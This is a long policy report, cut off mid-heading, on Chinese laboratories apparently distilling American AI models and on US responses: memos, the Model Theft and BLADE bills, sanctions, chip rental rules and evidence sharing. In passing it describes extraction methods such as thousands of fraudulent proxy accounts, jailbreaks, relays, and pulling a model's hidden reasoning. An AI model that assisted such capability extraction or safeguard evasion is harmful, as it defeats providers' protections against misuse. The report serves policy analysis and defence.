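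The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that distillation explains why K3 was so much closer to Fable 5 in programming than in hacking. Fable 5 blocks hacking requests, so a model trained on its outputs would have no hacking answers to learn from. If so, a safeguard against misuse also protects that skill from being copied, even when the provider does not know who is asking. K3's low hacking score fits this explanation but does not confirm it, because GLM-5.2 shows a similar weakness and Moonshot may simply have spent little effort on training K3 for these tasks.

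### What publication makes permanent

Moonshot published K3's weights in late July, along with a technical report and some of the software it uses to run the model, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Anyone can now keep a copy, train it further or distil it into another model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that developers lose control once they publish weights. Moonshot could not withdraw K3 now, because it cannot delete other people's copies.

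Anthropic has even less control over whatever Moonshot took from Claude. Other laboratories can now acquire some of it by training on K3's answers, without opening an Anthropic account or paying a reseller. Moonshot has already built K3.1 Pro on the same weights. A court or regulator could order an American company to stop using K3, but the order would not bind users in countries that ignored it.

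An API control therefore has to work before the copied material goes into a published model. Moonshot had promised to release K3's weights by a date only 48 days after Fable 5's launch on 9 June, and Fable was switched off for more than a third of that time. A provider that needed two months to link a group of accounts and identify the customer behind them would have finished too late. Anthropic had longer, about a year, for any answers Moonshot may have collected from older Claude models.

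Chip controls still have some effect after publication, because running a model of K3's size takes many chips. Even with each parameter compressed to four bits, the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 18 of them just to hold one copy. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after the launch because it didn't have enough computing power to meet demand. Limits on Claude's API no longer affect K3, but limits on chips can still restrict how many people use it and how quickly Moonshot trains a successor.

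## Penalties for foreign developers: the White House memo, the Model Theft Act and sanctions

The US government can still punish a developer that has published a model trained on Claude's answers, even though nobody can take those answers back. Penalties leave the API open to ordinary customers and are meant to make the consequences of copying outweigh its benefits. The White House raised the possibility of penalties in April 2026, and a House committee approved a bill along these lines the same month. By mid-November the government had apparently not penalised anyone for distillation.

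### The April memorandum

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal departments a memorandum known as NSTM-4. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called it the first major American response to the AI companies' complaints. Kratsios wrote that organisations based mainly in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. According to Asia Times, he described tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. He also wrote that the copies fall short of the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Three security agencies made a stronger claim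 in September, when they called distillation the core of Chinese development.

NSTM-4 imposes no penalties. In the passages that Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes, the administration promised to tell AI companies about foreign campaigns and the actors behind them, help the companies coordinate against attacks, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

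The next day, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. China's Foreign Ministry called the claims groundless, according to AP's *Trump Administration Vows Crackdown on Chinese Companies 'Exploiting' AI Models* (2026). A presidential memo in June was also defensive, telling the defense secretary and the head of the National Security Agency to work with companies on protecting advanced models from theft and copying (Government Executive, 2026).

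*AI Distillation Attacks*, a spring 2026 memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, points out three omissions in NSTM-4. Kratsios did not connect distillation with chip exports, address Chinese laboratories renting American chips in other countries, or name the legal powers he would use against offenders. The first two matter because a laboratory needs chips to train on the answers it has collected, so a government that sells chips to a laboratory undermines its own effort to keep that laboratory away from Claude.

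### What the Model Theft Act would punish

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later by 43 votes to 0. The bill would have officials identify foreign developers and resellers, publish the developers' names, and decide whether to restrict trade with them. It would not make distillation a crime.

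The central definition is that of a "model extraction attack": extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model. The model must belong to an American, and its owner must keep the weights private. The person querying it must also have done at least one of the following:

- got around an access control, an identity check or a geographical restriction;
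- used fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
- broken terms of service that specifically forbid training another model on the outputs.

The bill sets no minimum number of queries. Because any one of the three is enough, a foreign developer that opens an account under its own name and breaks the training clause would be committing an attack, just as MiniMax would have with its thousands of false accounts. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* ("US bill against AI model theft raises doubts, may hinder innovation"; 何, 2026) reports the objection that private contracts are a poor basis for federal sanctions because they vary and can change at any time. Critics want the definition to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) supports the bill but also calls for changes to protect legitimate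 research.

Officials could infer why the queries were sent from their volume, pattern and timing, their focus on particular capabilities, coordination between accounts, and a match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic used much the same evidence to attribute the February campaigns.

The bill applies to "entities of concern", which include any foreign person or company located in China or Russia, any company whose ultimate parent is there, and anyone acting under the direction of such a company. The Commerce Department could add other countries that are under an American arms embargo. The term also covers any other foreign person or company that carries out an extraction attack, so a German developer that distilled Claude could end up on the list, but an American developer could not.

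The bill covers the resale market separately by defining a "fraudulent account network provider" as a foreign entity that knowingly supplies accounts to customers whom the model's owner excludes because of their location. The definition applies even if those customers aren't distilling anything. An ordinary programmer in Beijing counts as an entity of concern, so a relay that serves only students would meet the definition. The bill exempts services that only disguise users' locations so they can reach the internet for free expression, which protects most VPNs.

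The definition in the bill as introduced covers only foreign entities, so a Delaware shell company that resells Claude to Chinese customers would probably fall outside it. Officials could still pursue a foreign owner.

The bill also excludes any training that complies with the owner's terms or has the owner's permission.

### Assessment, publication and the vote on listing

Within 180 days of enactment, officials would have to determine which entities of concern had carried out extraction attacks or run account networks, how they did it, and whether a foreign government had helped. The bill as introduced gave this task, and the power to add countries, to the State Department, but a committee amendment moved both to Commerce. A report to Congress would follow within 210 days of enactment, with annual updates for three years. Commerce would also publish advice on defences and set up a confidential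 channel for companies to report attacks. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that all this would cost $35 million up to 2031.

The bill would put the attackers' names on a public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". The list would cover attacks "in the past year", which could exclude the best-known cases. If the president signed the bill on 1 January 2027 and officials used the full 180 days, they would finish on 30 June 2027. The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 would be too old by then, as would the one it attributed to Alibaba, which ended on 5 June 2026. Moonshot's alleged copying of Fable 5 in July 2026 would still count.

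Much of the evidence for the list would come from the American companies that say they are the victims. 何 reports proposals for Congress to require a public summary of the evidence for each accusation. The bill as introduced makes that difficult, because officials could not publish a company's confidential information without its permission. It also gives listed companies no procedure for contesting an accusation. The errors in September's joint advisory, which named models that did not exist during the stated period, show why outsiders would want to check the evidence.

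Just Security sees the assessment as a remedy for this problem. Sanctions are usually based on secret files, but this report would have to be unclassified, apart from an optional classified annex. Just Security hopes it would show how much each laboratory depended on distillation, which company disclosures have not shown. However, the bill calls for an assessment of the attacks' economic and security consequences, and does not expressly require an estimate of how much the attacks contributed to each model.

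A government committee would then vote on whether to put the offenders on the Entity List. Read literally, the introduced text limits the vote to attacks that take place after the assessment is complete. The vote is due by day 210, so if the assessment took the full 180 days, the committee would have 30 days of new activity to judge. Past attacks could still lead to financial sanctions, because the bill would allow, but not require, the president to block the property of anyone identified in the first assessment or a later one. Blocking would not apply to food, medicine, humanitarian aid or American intelligence work.

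### Progress in Congress

The full House had not passed the bill by 15 November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. No vote has been publicly reported since. Just Security suggested in the spring that the bill might become part of the annual defence authorisation act. Unless it is enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

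The Senate has a similar bill, S. 5252, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, or BLADE Act. Senator Bill Hagerty introduced it on 5 August with Tim Scott and two Democrats, Andy Kim and Catherine Cortez Masto. According to the Office of Senator Bill Hagerty's *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026), it would also publicly expose foreign attackers and authorise export controls and financial sanctions. PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills, describes definitions and deadlines close to those in the House version. The bill went to the Banking Committee, which Scott chairs.

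### What an Entity List entry would add

The executive branch can put a developer on the Entity List without either bill. Officials need only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the developer has acted against American security or foreign policy interests. BIS would then normally refuse licences to supply it.

The listing would change little about API access for a developer that already buys Claude through relays, because Anthropic already refuses to serve it and BIS has said in published opinions that remote use of software is not an export. The listing would have more effect on the developer's access to chips. In January 2026 Commerce began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 and a comparable AMD chip to Chinese companies case by case, instead of presuming denial. A listed developer would lose that legal source, but it could still smuggle chips, or rent them abroad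 within the limits of the November rule.

BIS already listed one of the accused developers, Zhipu AI (now Z.AI), in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. By June 2026 Z.AI's GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model at hacking tasks, and in September the American security agencies named the company as a distiller. The listing evidently did not stop Z.AI from building competitive models or, if the agencies are right, from copying American ones. It may have slowed the company, but nobody can observe how Z.AI would have done with unrestricted access to chips.

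A listed company can also move work to a new subsidiary. Just Security cites research by Kharon, a risk intelligence company, which found that listed Chinese technology firms had set up unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. BIS wrote a rule that would automatically cover any company at least half owned by a listed one, but suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China. The Model Theft Act would let the committee vote on such affiliates too.

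### Financial sanctions

Treasury sanctions reach further because they can bar Americans from all dealings with a company. A Just Security article proposes penalties in three phases. Commerce would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. The president would then declare a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), ban American cloud companies from renting computing power to the three developers for training, and sanction individual executives, engineers and resellers. If the copying continued, the government would block the developers' property and threaten foreign cloud companies that kept serving them. At each phase, the government would state what the developers had to do to get the measures lifted.

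| Measure | Who would have to stop dealing with the developer | What the developer would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Suppliers of American chips, software and equipment | Chips it already has, and much rented computing |
| Ban on renting out training capacity | American cloud companies | Foreign clouds |
| Treasury list of Chinese military-industrial companies | American investors in its securities | Chinese and other foreign investors |
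| Pentagon list of Chinese military companies | US military procurement, under rules taking effect in 2026 and 2027 | Private customers |
| Full blocking | Americans generally, including banks and cloud hosts | Its home market and payments in yuan |

Full blocking sanctions would most hurt developers that want to sell abroad. Overseas customers often pay in dollars, and those payments usually pass through American banks. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot on their cloud platforms, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The three American companies would have to end any commercial arrangement with a blocked developer. It is less clear whether an American company could keep using weights it had already downloaded for free, and Just Security acknowledges that this raises hard questions.

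Blocking sanctions would hurt a reseller that is a shell company with an Amazon contract more than one that runs a relay in Haidian and takes only yuan. Resellers that take cryptocurrency fall in between, because issuers of the main dollar stablecoins can freeze individual wallets.

Sanctions could also expose American API providers to civil penalties, which Treasury can impose on a company that dealt with a blocked party without knowing it. If Moonshot were blocked and kept querying Claude through a relay, Anthropic could in principle be in violation, unless the exemption for informational materials applied. American providers would therefore have a legal reason to find out who their customers' customers are. Industry groups have already complained about the burden on cloud companies.

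### Where the proposals differ

IAPS and Just Security both favour the Entity List but disagree about what should follow. In a March 2026 memo, IAPS asked the government to consider sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. This law requires the president to identify foreigners who knowingly took part in or benefited from significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft seriously threatens national security or the economy. He must then impose at least five of twelve listed sanctions. The law also covers anyone who gave significant support to the theft, which IAPS thinks could include resellers and aggregators. The government first used the law on 24 February 2026.

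However, a model's answers may not be trade secrets, because the law protects only information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and Anthropic sells Claude's answers to the public. IAPS suggests that the capabilities a copier extracts might qualify together even if no single answer does, but concedes that this interpretation would be novel. It later proposed that Congress settle the question by stating in the Model Theft Act that extraction attacks count as activity connected to trade secret theft.

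Just Security prefers to rely on national security powers because they do not depend on who owns the outputs. Criminal charges for using false credentials to get past access restrictions might fit the conduct better than trade secret charges, but American courts would have trouble reaching defendants in China. Just Security also wants sanctions left to the president's discretion rather than required by law, because the threat of sanctions is useful in bargaining only if he can decide not to impose them.

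In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) thinks the government already has the legal powers it needs. Fedasiuk would punish industrial-scale fraud but not distillation itself, because every AI laboratory uses distillation and a ban would be unenforceable. This is narrower than the Model Theft Act, under which breaking the terms of service is enough to incur penalties. Fedasiuk expects that ending distillation attacks would slow Chinese developers but not stop them, because they do serious research of their own.

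CNAS considers distillation more important. It argues in a June 2026 report that well-funded companies in a highly competitive market would not keep running such campaigns unless they benefited from them, and that policymakers have enough evidence to act. The first argument is plausible, but it shows only that the answers are worth more to the companies than the small price they pay for them. CNAS acknowledges that measuring the benefit directly would require training the same model with and without the copied data, which could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It suggests smaller controlled experiments, closer study of Chinese developers' public statements, and more investigation of the resale market.

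How large a penalty is justified depends partly on how much distillation contributes to Chinese models, which is contested. Stopping distillation might be worth a serious dispute with Beijing if it accounts for most of a model's quality. Some estimates for Kimi K3 imply that it accounts for a couple of months' progress, which would make the case for full blocking sanctions much weaker.

### Threats without designations

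On 21 July, five days after K3's release, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft". According to Fedasiuk, he said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. If officials have a reliable test for these watermarks, and can rule out that the Chinese models picked up the text from ordinary web pages, the test could provide evidence that does not depend on a company's account logs.

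No sanctions had followed by mid-October. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reported that the government had not added any developer to the Entity List over distillation, despite two months of speculation that it would. Hansen was still calling for such listings in mid-November. There is no public evidence that the autumn talks between the United States and China delayed a decision, but they could have, since the government had already suspended its affiliates rule for the sake of the trade truce.

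China had also threatened countermeasures in July. It can do little to punish American AI companies directly, because they do hardly any business there. Just Security expects it to restrict critical minerals instead, as it has before. The United States has almost no capacity to separate heavy rare earths, which manufacturers need for strong magnets, so Chinese restrictions could hurt industries with no connection to AI. Just Security recommends reducing the risk by tying each step to documented conduct and preparing for retaliation. But developers may still doubt that the United States will carry out its threats, because retaliation would so obviously hurt it.

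### Sharing evidence between competitors

Any penalty requires evidence, which is scattered because a laboratory can query the same OpenAI model through OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. CNAS sorts the available clues into four categories: prompt content, the identity behind the account, the network used, and behaviour over time.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum, but antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on. If they all cut off the same reseller after sharing information about it, the reseller could accuse them of a boycott. Bloomberg reported in April that uncertainty about the law was limiting what the companies shared. According to Just Security, narrow exchanges about security would probably survive in court, where judges would weigh the benefits against any harm to competition. Company lawyers may still advise against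 such exchanges, because courts would judge each one separately and only after it had happened.

The government has resolved this kind of doubt before. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that antitrust law should not impede legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information, and in 2015 Congress wrote a similar protection into law. The Law Reform Institute, a policy group, has asked the two agencies for a statement on distillation. IAPS wants the government to investigate the legal barriers before Congress removes any.

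The Model Theft Act provides a channel between companies and the government but does not protect companies that share information with each other. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) describes a separate bill that would, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, introduced on 23 July. Companies could share information in good faith for the sole purpose of preventing, investigating or reducing AI security risks, and the attorney general could go to court to stop abuse. They could also agree to delay or limit the release of high-risk models, after giving written notice. Competition authorities may find these agreements harder to accept, because rivals could use a joint delay to protect their existing products. Google is the only large AI developer on the published list of supporters.

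A House bill from October would instead have the National Institute of Standards and Technology define a distillation attack and write voluntary guidance on preventing one (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Pat Harrigan, one of the bill's sponsors, believes China is deliberately staying six to 12 months behind and copying American advances for 5 to 10% of the cost. The guidance would mostly help smaller providers and aggregators, which have less experience than Anthropic or OpenAI in spotting these attacks.

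Even with an antitrust exemption, contracts may also prevent companies from sharing information. Amazon promises customers who use Claude on its cloud platform that it won't share their prompts or Claude's answers with Anthropic, the model's developer. Anthropic may therefore be unable to see a campaign that runs through Amazon, even if both companies want to stop it. The promise covers prompts and answers, so Amazon might still be able to pass on a suspicious account's payment details or network address, subject to privacy law.

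## Access limits and chip rules together: the delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

American providers strengthened their defences against distillation in the autumn of 2026, and in November the Commerce Department restricted the rental of chips to Chinese companies abroad. Late that month, Reuters and The Information reported that these measures were slowing Chinese developers. The reports are the closest thing so far to evidence of what access limits achieve, but they rely on a few unnamed sources and concern two overlapping controls.

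### What the sources said

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) carries the Reuters report of 26 November. Two people familiar with the matter said Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so. One of them said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. This person added that Z.AI had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but that the new computing limits could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters.

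Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. According to Reuters' sources, it expects a gap of a year or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely, which would put Kimi K4 around mid-2027. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that safeguards had already slowed the company's work, according to a person familiar with it, and that Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's latest models instead.

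The day before, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* had described a simultaneous clampdown by the US government and American AI companies. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), a German trade article summarising that story, OpenAI and Anthropic had since September been giving worse answers to suspicious requests or passing them to weaker models. The article also reports that researchers at DeepSeek estimated in October that Chinese models, then three to six months behind, could fall nine months behind if distillation stopped altogether.

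By that estimate, distillation is worth three to six months of progress, while outsiders' estimates implied two months or less for Kimi K3. DeepSeek's researchers know far more than outsiders do about how Chinese models are built, and they made their estimate before the new chip rule, so it probably concerns distillation alone. But they were forecasting what would happen if distillation stopped completely, which it has not.

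Many outlets repeated the story, but almost all relied on Reuters, The Information or both, and those two outlets may have spoken to some of the same people. Reuters' explanation for GLM-5.5's delay comes from one person, whose job and employer are unknown.

### The chip rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could not freely import Nvidia's best chips, but they could rent them in other countries. According to KIberblick, The Information reported that Nvidia chips abroad had been crucial to developing K3, and the White House had accused Moonshot in July of using such chips in Thailand. Around the start of June, the US government clarified that its chip limits also cover Chinese-owned companies and subsidiaries based overseas, as Gizmochina (2026) reported. The clarification addressed purchases through foreign subsidiaries, but Chinese developers could still rent chips in data centres they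 did not own.

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule against such rentals on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as a 132-page "interim final rule", which let the Commerce Department skip the usual public consultation. The rule is meant to make it harder for companies headquartered in China and other countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips.

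The rule requires a licence to supply advanced American chips to a data centre abroad that provides such companies with computing power above a threshold. KIberblick puts that threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s. The rule also requires new licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saw a higher than normal risk that chips would be diverted. Because the licence covers the supply of chips, Commerce could restrict rentals without arguing, as it did over Claude Fable 5, that remote use is itself an export.

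Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until about mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Those that expect a refusal may drop these customers sooner. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were sounding out American clients to replace Chinese demand, and that the hourly rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip had fallen 7% since the end of October, from $7.72 to $7.19. Both suggest that the licence requirement is already having an effect, although rental prices also fall when new supply arrives.

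Moonshot is more exposed than Z.AI because it trains its models on rented chips abroad. It has stepped up its search for capacity in Europe, where the same threshold applies, and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.AI has partly switched on its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips. Experts cited in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expect the rules to reduce access in the short term and give Beijing more reason to develop its own advanced chips.

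### Which measure could have caused which delay

Timing separates the two controls better than the sources do.

| Reported outcome | Status in late November | API defences as a cause | Chip rule as a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.5 missed its November date | Had happened | Possible, since providers tightened them from September | Unlikely, since the rule took effect on 19 November |
| GLM-5.5 slips into 2027 | Forecast by one person | Possible | The reason the source gave |
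| Moonshot's work slowed | Had happened, according to one person | The reason the source gave | Unlikely |
| Moonshot's release interval doubles | Forecast, if it loses all overseas computing | Not the reason given | The reason the sources gave |

Of the two measures, only API defences could therefore account for much of the delay so far. The reports' most dramatic figure, the doubling of Moonshot's interval, is a forecast about chips.

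Chinese developers still had access to American models then, however. In late October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September. OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra's hidden reasoning was easy to extract until its successor arrived in November. In early December, The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported that many Chinese developers had since turned to Google's latest models.

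Switching to another teacher still takes time, because the developer has to find accounts, adapt its prompts, and check whether the new teacher's answers improve its student. A delay of weeks or a few months would fit that explanation, and would shrink once the developer had switched. If Google then tightened its defences, the developer would have to start again with fewer strong models to choose from.

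### The Reuters review of Chinese documents

On 17 November Reuters published a broader investigation, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents, and interviewed people involved. They concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. Companies had written software to automate it, and specialist workers prepared the training material. Government documents encouraged distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but did not instruct companies to distil American models.

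In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had GPT-4o mini translate them. They trained a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored this material, then trained some of the smaller models in the Qwen family on it. A team from the food-delivery company Meituan and the same Shanghai university published a paper in February 2026 for which GPT-4o wrote plans for coordinating several AI agents on a programming problem.

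These projects look very different from the campaigns Anthropic reported. Anyone with a single account could collect 5,000 answers in 50 days by making 100 requests a day, without the coordinated traffic that exposed MiniMax. The February 2026 paper also used a teacher model that OpenAI had released in May 2024. Defences built around the newest models and the largest customers would hardly affect this work. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original research and leave developers dependent on more advanced providers.

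A review like this shows that a practice exists and what forms it takes, but not how common it is, because the result depends on which documents the reporters looked for. It also covers only what organisations were willing to write down. A laboratory that queries Claude through thousands of false accounts, for example, is unlikely to describe them in a patent. The documents also cannot show how good a student model would have been without the answers from American models.

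Reuters' interviewees disagreed on that last point. A US official said Washington believed industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### Substitutes or complements

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation attracts developers short of computing power because they can use the answer to one expensive query repeatedly. By this account, a model's answers substitute for chips. But Anthropic argues that distillation at scale needs chips, which would make answers and chips complements.

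The difference can be stated exactly. Let Q(*chips*, *access*) be the quality of the best model a laboratory can build, with 1 for an input it can get freely and 0 for one that controls restrict. Chips and API access are substitutes if

Q(1,1) − Q(1,0) < Q(0,1) − Q(0,0)

The inequality means that API access improves a laboratory's model more when the laboratory is short of chips than when it has plenty. If the inequality is reversed, API access and chips are complements.

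If chips and API access are substitutes, a laboratory that loses one will rely more on the other, so a leak in either control weakens both. Copying should then increase each time the chip rules tighten, and losing both inputs should hurt laboratories more than the sum of losing each alone. If chips and access are complements, tighter chip rules should reduce copying. Restricting either input also makes the other less useful, so a second control adds less once the first works.

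IAPS endorses Anthropic's argument and concludes that chip controls can directly limit how much a laboratory copies. But it also says that API access lets copiers get around those controls in part. It cites Epoch AI data showing that OpenAI and Anthropic had spent more than $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024, which a copier does not have to match. Both claims can be true if they apply to different stages of training.

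A rough calculation shows how far apart those stages are. Training takes about

C = 6 × N × D

arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* the number of tokens. Suppose that *N* is 50 billion and that a laboratory rents 750 H100s, about the new threshold, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Fine-tuning on 400 billion tokens, the top of Nathan Lambert's estimate for the MiniMax and Moonshot campaigns combined, would take less than five days. Training a base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did for V3, would take about 170 days on the same chips.

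Imitation therefore fits easily under the new threshold, but Anthropic's argument holds for building the base model and for reinforcement learning. Chips and answers are complements for a laboratory without a strong base model, but partly substitutes for a laboratory that has one, because more answers can replace some of the computing it would otherwise spend finding good solutions by trial and error.

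The laboratories' known behaviour partly fits each theory. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Z.AI, Moonshot and DeepSeek were short of computing power. The shortage evidently did not discourage copying, since in September Anthropic tied more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot alone. That favours the substitution theory, although the shortages Caixin described mainly affected service to customers. On the other side, the largest single campaign Anthropic had reported by June was by operators affiliated with Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business and is hardly the Chinese developer most short of chips.

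Moonshot reportedly responded to the new restrictions by looking for other American models to replace Claude and GPT, and for other chips to replace the ones it might lose. This doesn't show whether it could easily substitute computing for API access, either. A company that could might have responded to the API defences by renting more computing, but by late November both computing and API access were becoming harder to get.

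### Other reasons for a late model

GLM-5.5 would be hard to finish on time even with unrestricted access to Claude. It has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4, which Z.AI released in November. Larger models need more chips, and problems that do not appear in a small training run can halt a big one. If Z.AI is moving any of the training to its new data centre, its engineers also have to adapt their software to Chinese chips.

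Z.AI was short of computing power well before the providers' autumn defences. In January it cut sales of its coding subscription to 20% of their earlier level, according to Caixin Global, and it later raised prices and refunded some customers. Chips that are serving subscribers cannot be used for training. Also in January, the company's founder, Tang Jie, told a conference in Beijing, "The truth may be that the gap is actually widening," according to GovConWire. If Anthropic's account is right, MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek were copying Claude on a large scale at around that time.

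Z.AI released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, three days before the Reuters report. The model is built on an existing one with 750 billion parameters, and Z.AI says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. Constantin calls it a stopgap. If Z.AI's claim is accurate, though, the company could improve its models without the larger GLM-5.5 and had less reason to hurry it. The smaller model also suits a developer short of chips, since at four bits per parameter its weights fit on five H100s, while those of a 3-trillion-parameter model need 19. Whether or not GLM-5.4 was a stopgap, stronger defences had not stopped Z.AI from releasing new models, and some of its engineers may have worked on GLM-5.4 instead of GLM-5.5.

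Moonshot's six-month baseline is also open to question. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and K3 in July 2026, with several versions between them. Whether a year's wait for K4 would be a slowdown depends on which of those versions count as major releases. Moonshot also published Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, in the middle of the reported crackdown.

People close to a late project have reasons to blame Washington. Foreign restrictions are a less embarrassing explanation than a failed training run, and a developer that wants subsidies or scarce domestic chips benefits from appearing to be harmed by them. Blaming the safeguards against distillation, however, implies that Z.AI had been relying on copied answers, which the company would hardly want to advertise. That makes the claim somewhat more credible if the source was speaking for Z.AI, but less so if the source was a rival or a disgruntled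 investor. American providers also gain from any report that their defences work.

### Data that would separate the causes

The most useful record would be Z.AI's own dated log of GLM-5.5's development, which would show whether the company was waiting for training data, for chips, or for engineers to fix a fault. Outsiders are unlikely to see such a log, but model providers and data centres have records that could partly replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI could publish weekly counts of the exchanges they attribute to each developer, starting before September. If Z.AI's traffic did not fall before the delay, the providers' defences probably did not cause it. A fall would be weaker evidence that they did, because Z.AI might have moved to accounts the providers had not detected. Data centres could report how many chip-hours Chinese companies rented before and after 19 November.

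The next models will also give some evidence about the cause. If Chinese models keep growing in size and knowledge but fall behind in agentic coding, a main target of the February campaigns, the API defences are the more likely cause. A chip shortage would more probably lead to smaller models or longer gaps between new base models.

Differences between companies could also help separate the effects of the chip rule from those of access limits. The chip rule should slow Moonshot more than Z.AI, because Moonshot depends more on rented chips abroad, while tighter access limits at Google should mostly affect developers that have switched to Gemini. Comparing how much each company's release interval changed would remove influences common to them all, such as a general slowdown in the field. But there are only a handful of Chinese developers, each with one or two major releases a year, so the comparison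 wouldn't mean much until at least late 2027.

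## What access limits cost lawful customers and researchers

The defences that may be slowing Z.AI and Moonshot also affect people who have no plans to build a rival model. Some live in a restricted country or work for a restricted company. Others lose their accounts by mistake, or do research that detectors flag as distillation.

### Users in China and at Chinese-owned firms

Anthropic's exclusion of China applies to a student in Wuhan as much as to DeepSeek. It also covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a German engineer who works for one in Munich may be unable to use Claude at work.

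Many excluded users turn to relays, including the researchers who wrote the 187 academic papers that Zhang and colleagues found. If a relay swapped in a cheaper model, a paper may report results for a model that the researchers never tested. Such errors can also mislead scientists elsewhere who rely on these papers.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes people into channels that nobody audits. The paper is mainly about open-weight models, but the relay market is also such a channel. It cites a 2025 Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. It also notes that only 30 countries have public cloud data centres with AI chips, so users in most countries must query models abroad or download smaller ones.

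Customers who believe they are eligible can also lose access under location rules. In *None-US Claude users*, Amir6 describes losing a top-tier subscription on 17 June 2026, after more than two years as a customer. Anthropic cited "suspicious signals" of a breach of its supported-country policy in an email and refunded the membership. This is only the customer's account, and Anthropic may have had evidence that Amir6 did not know about.

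### Identity documents, faces and stored prompts

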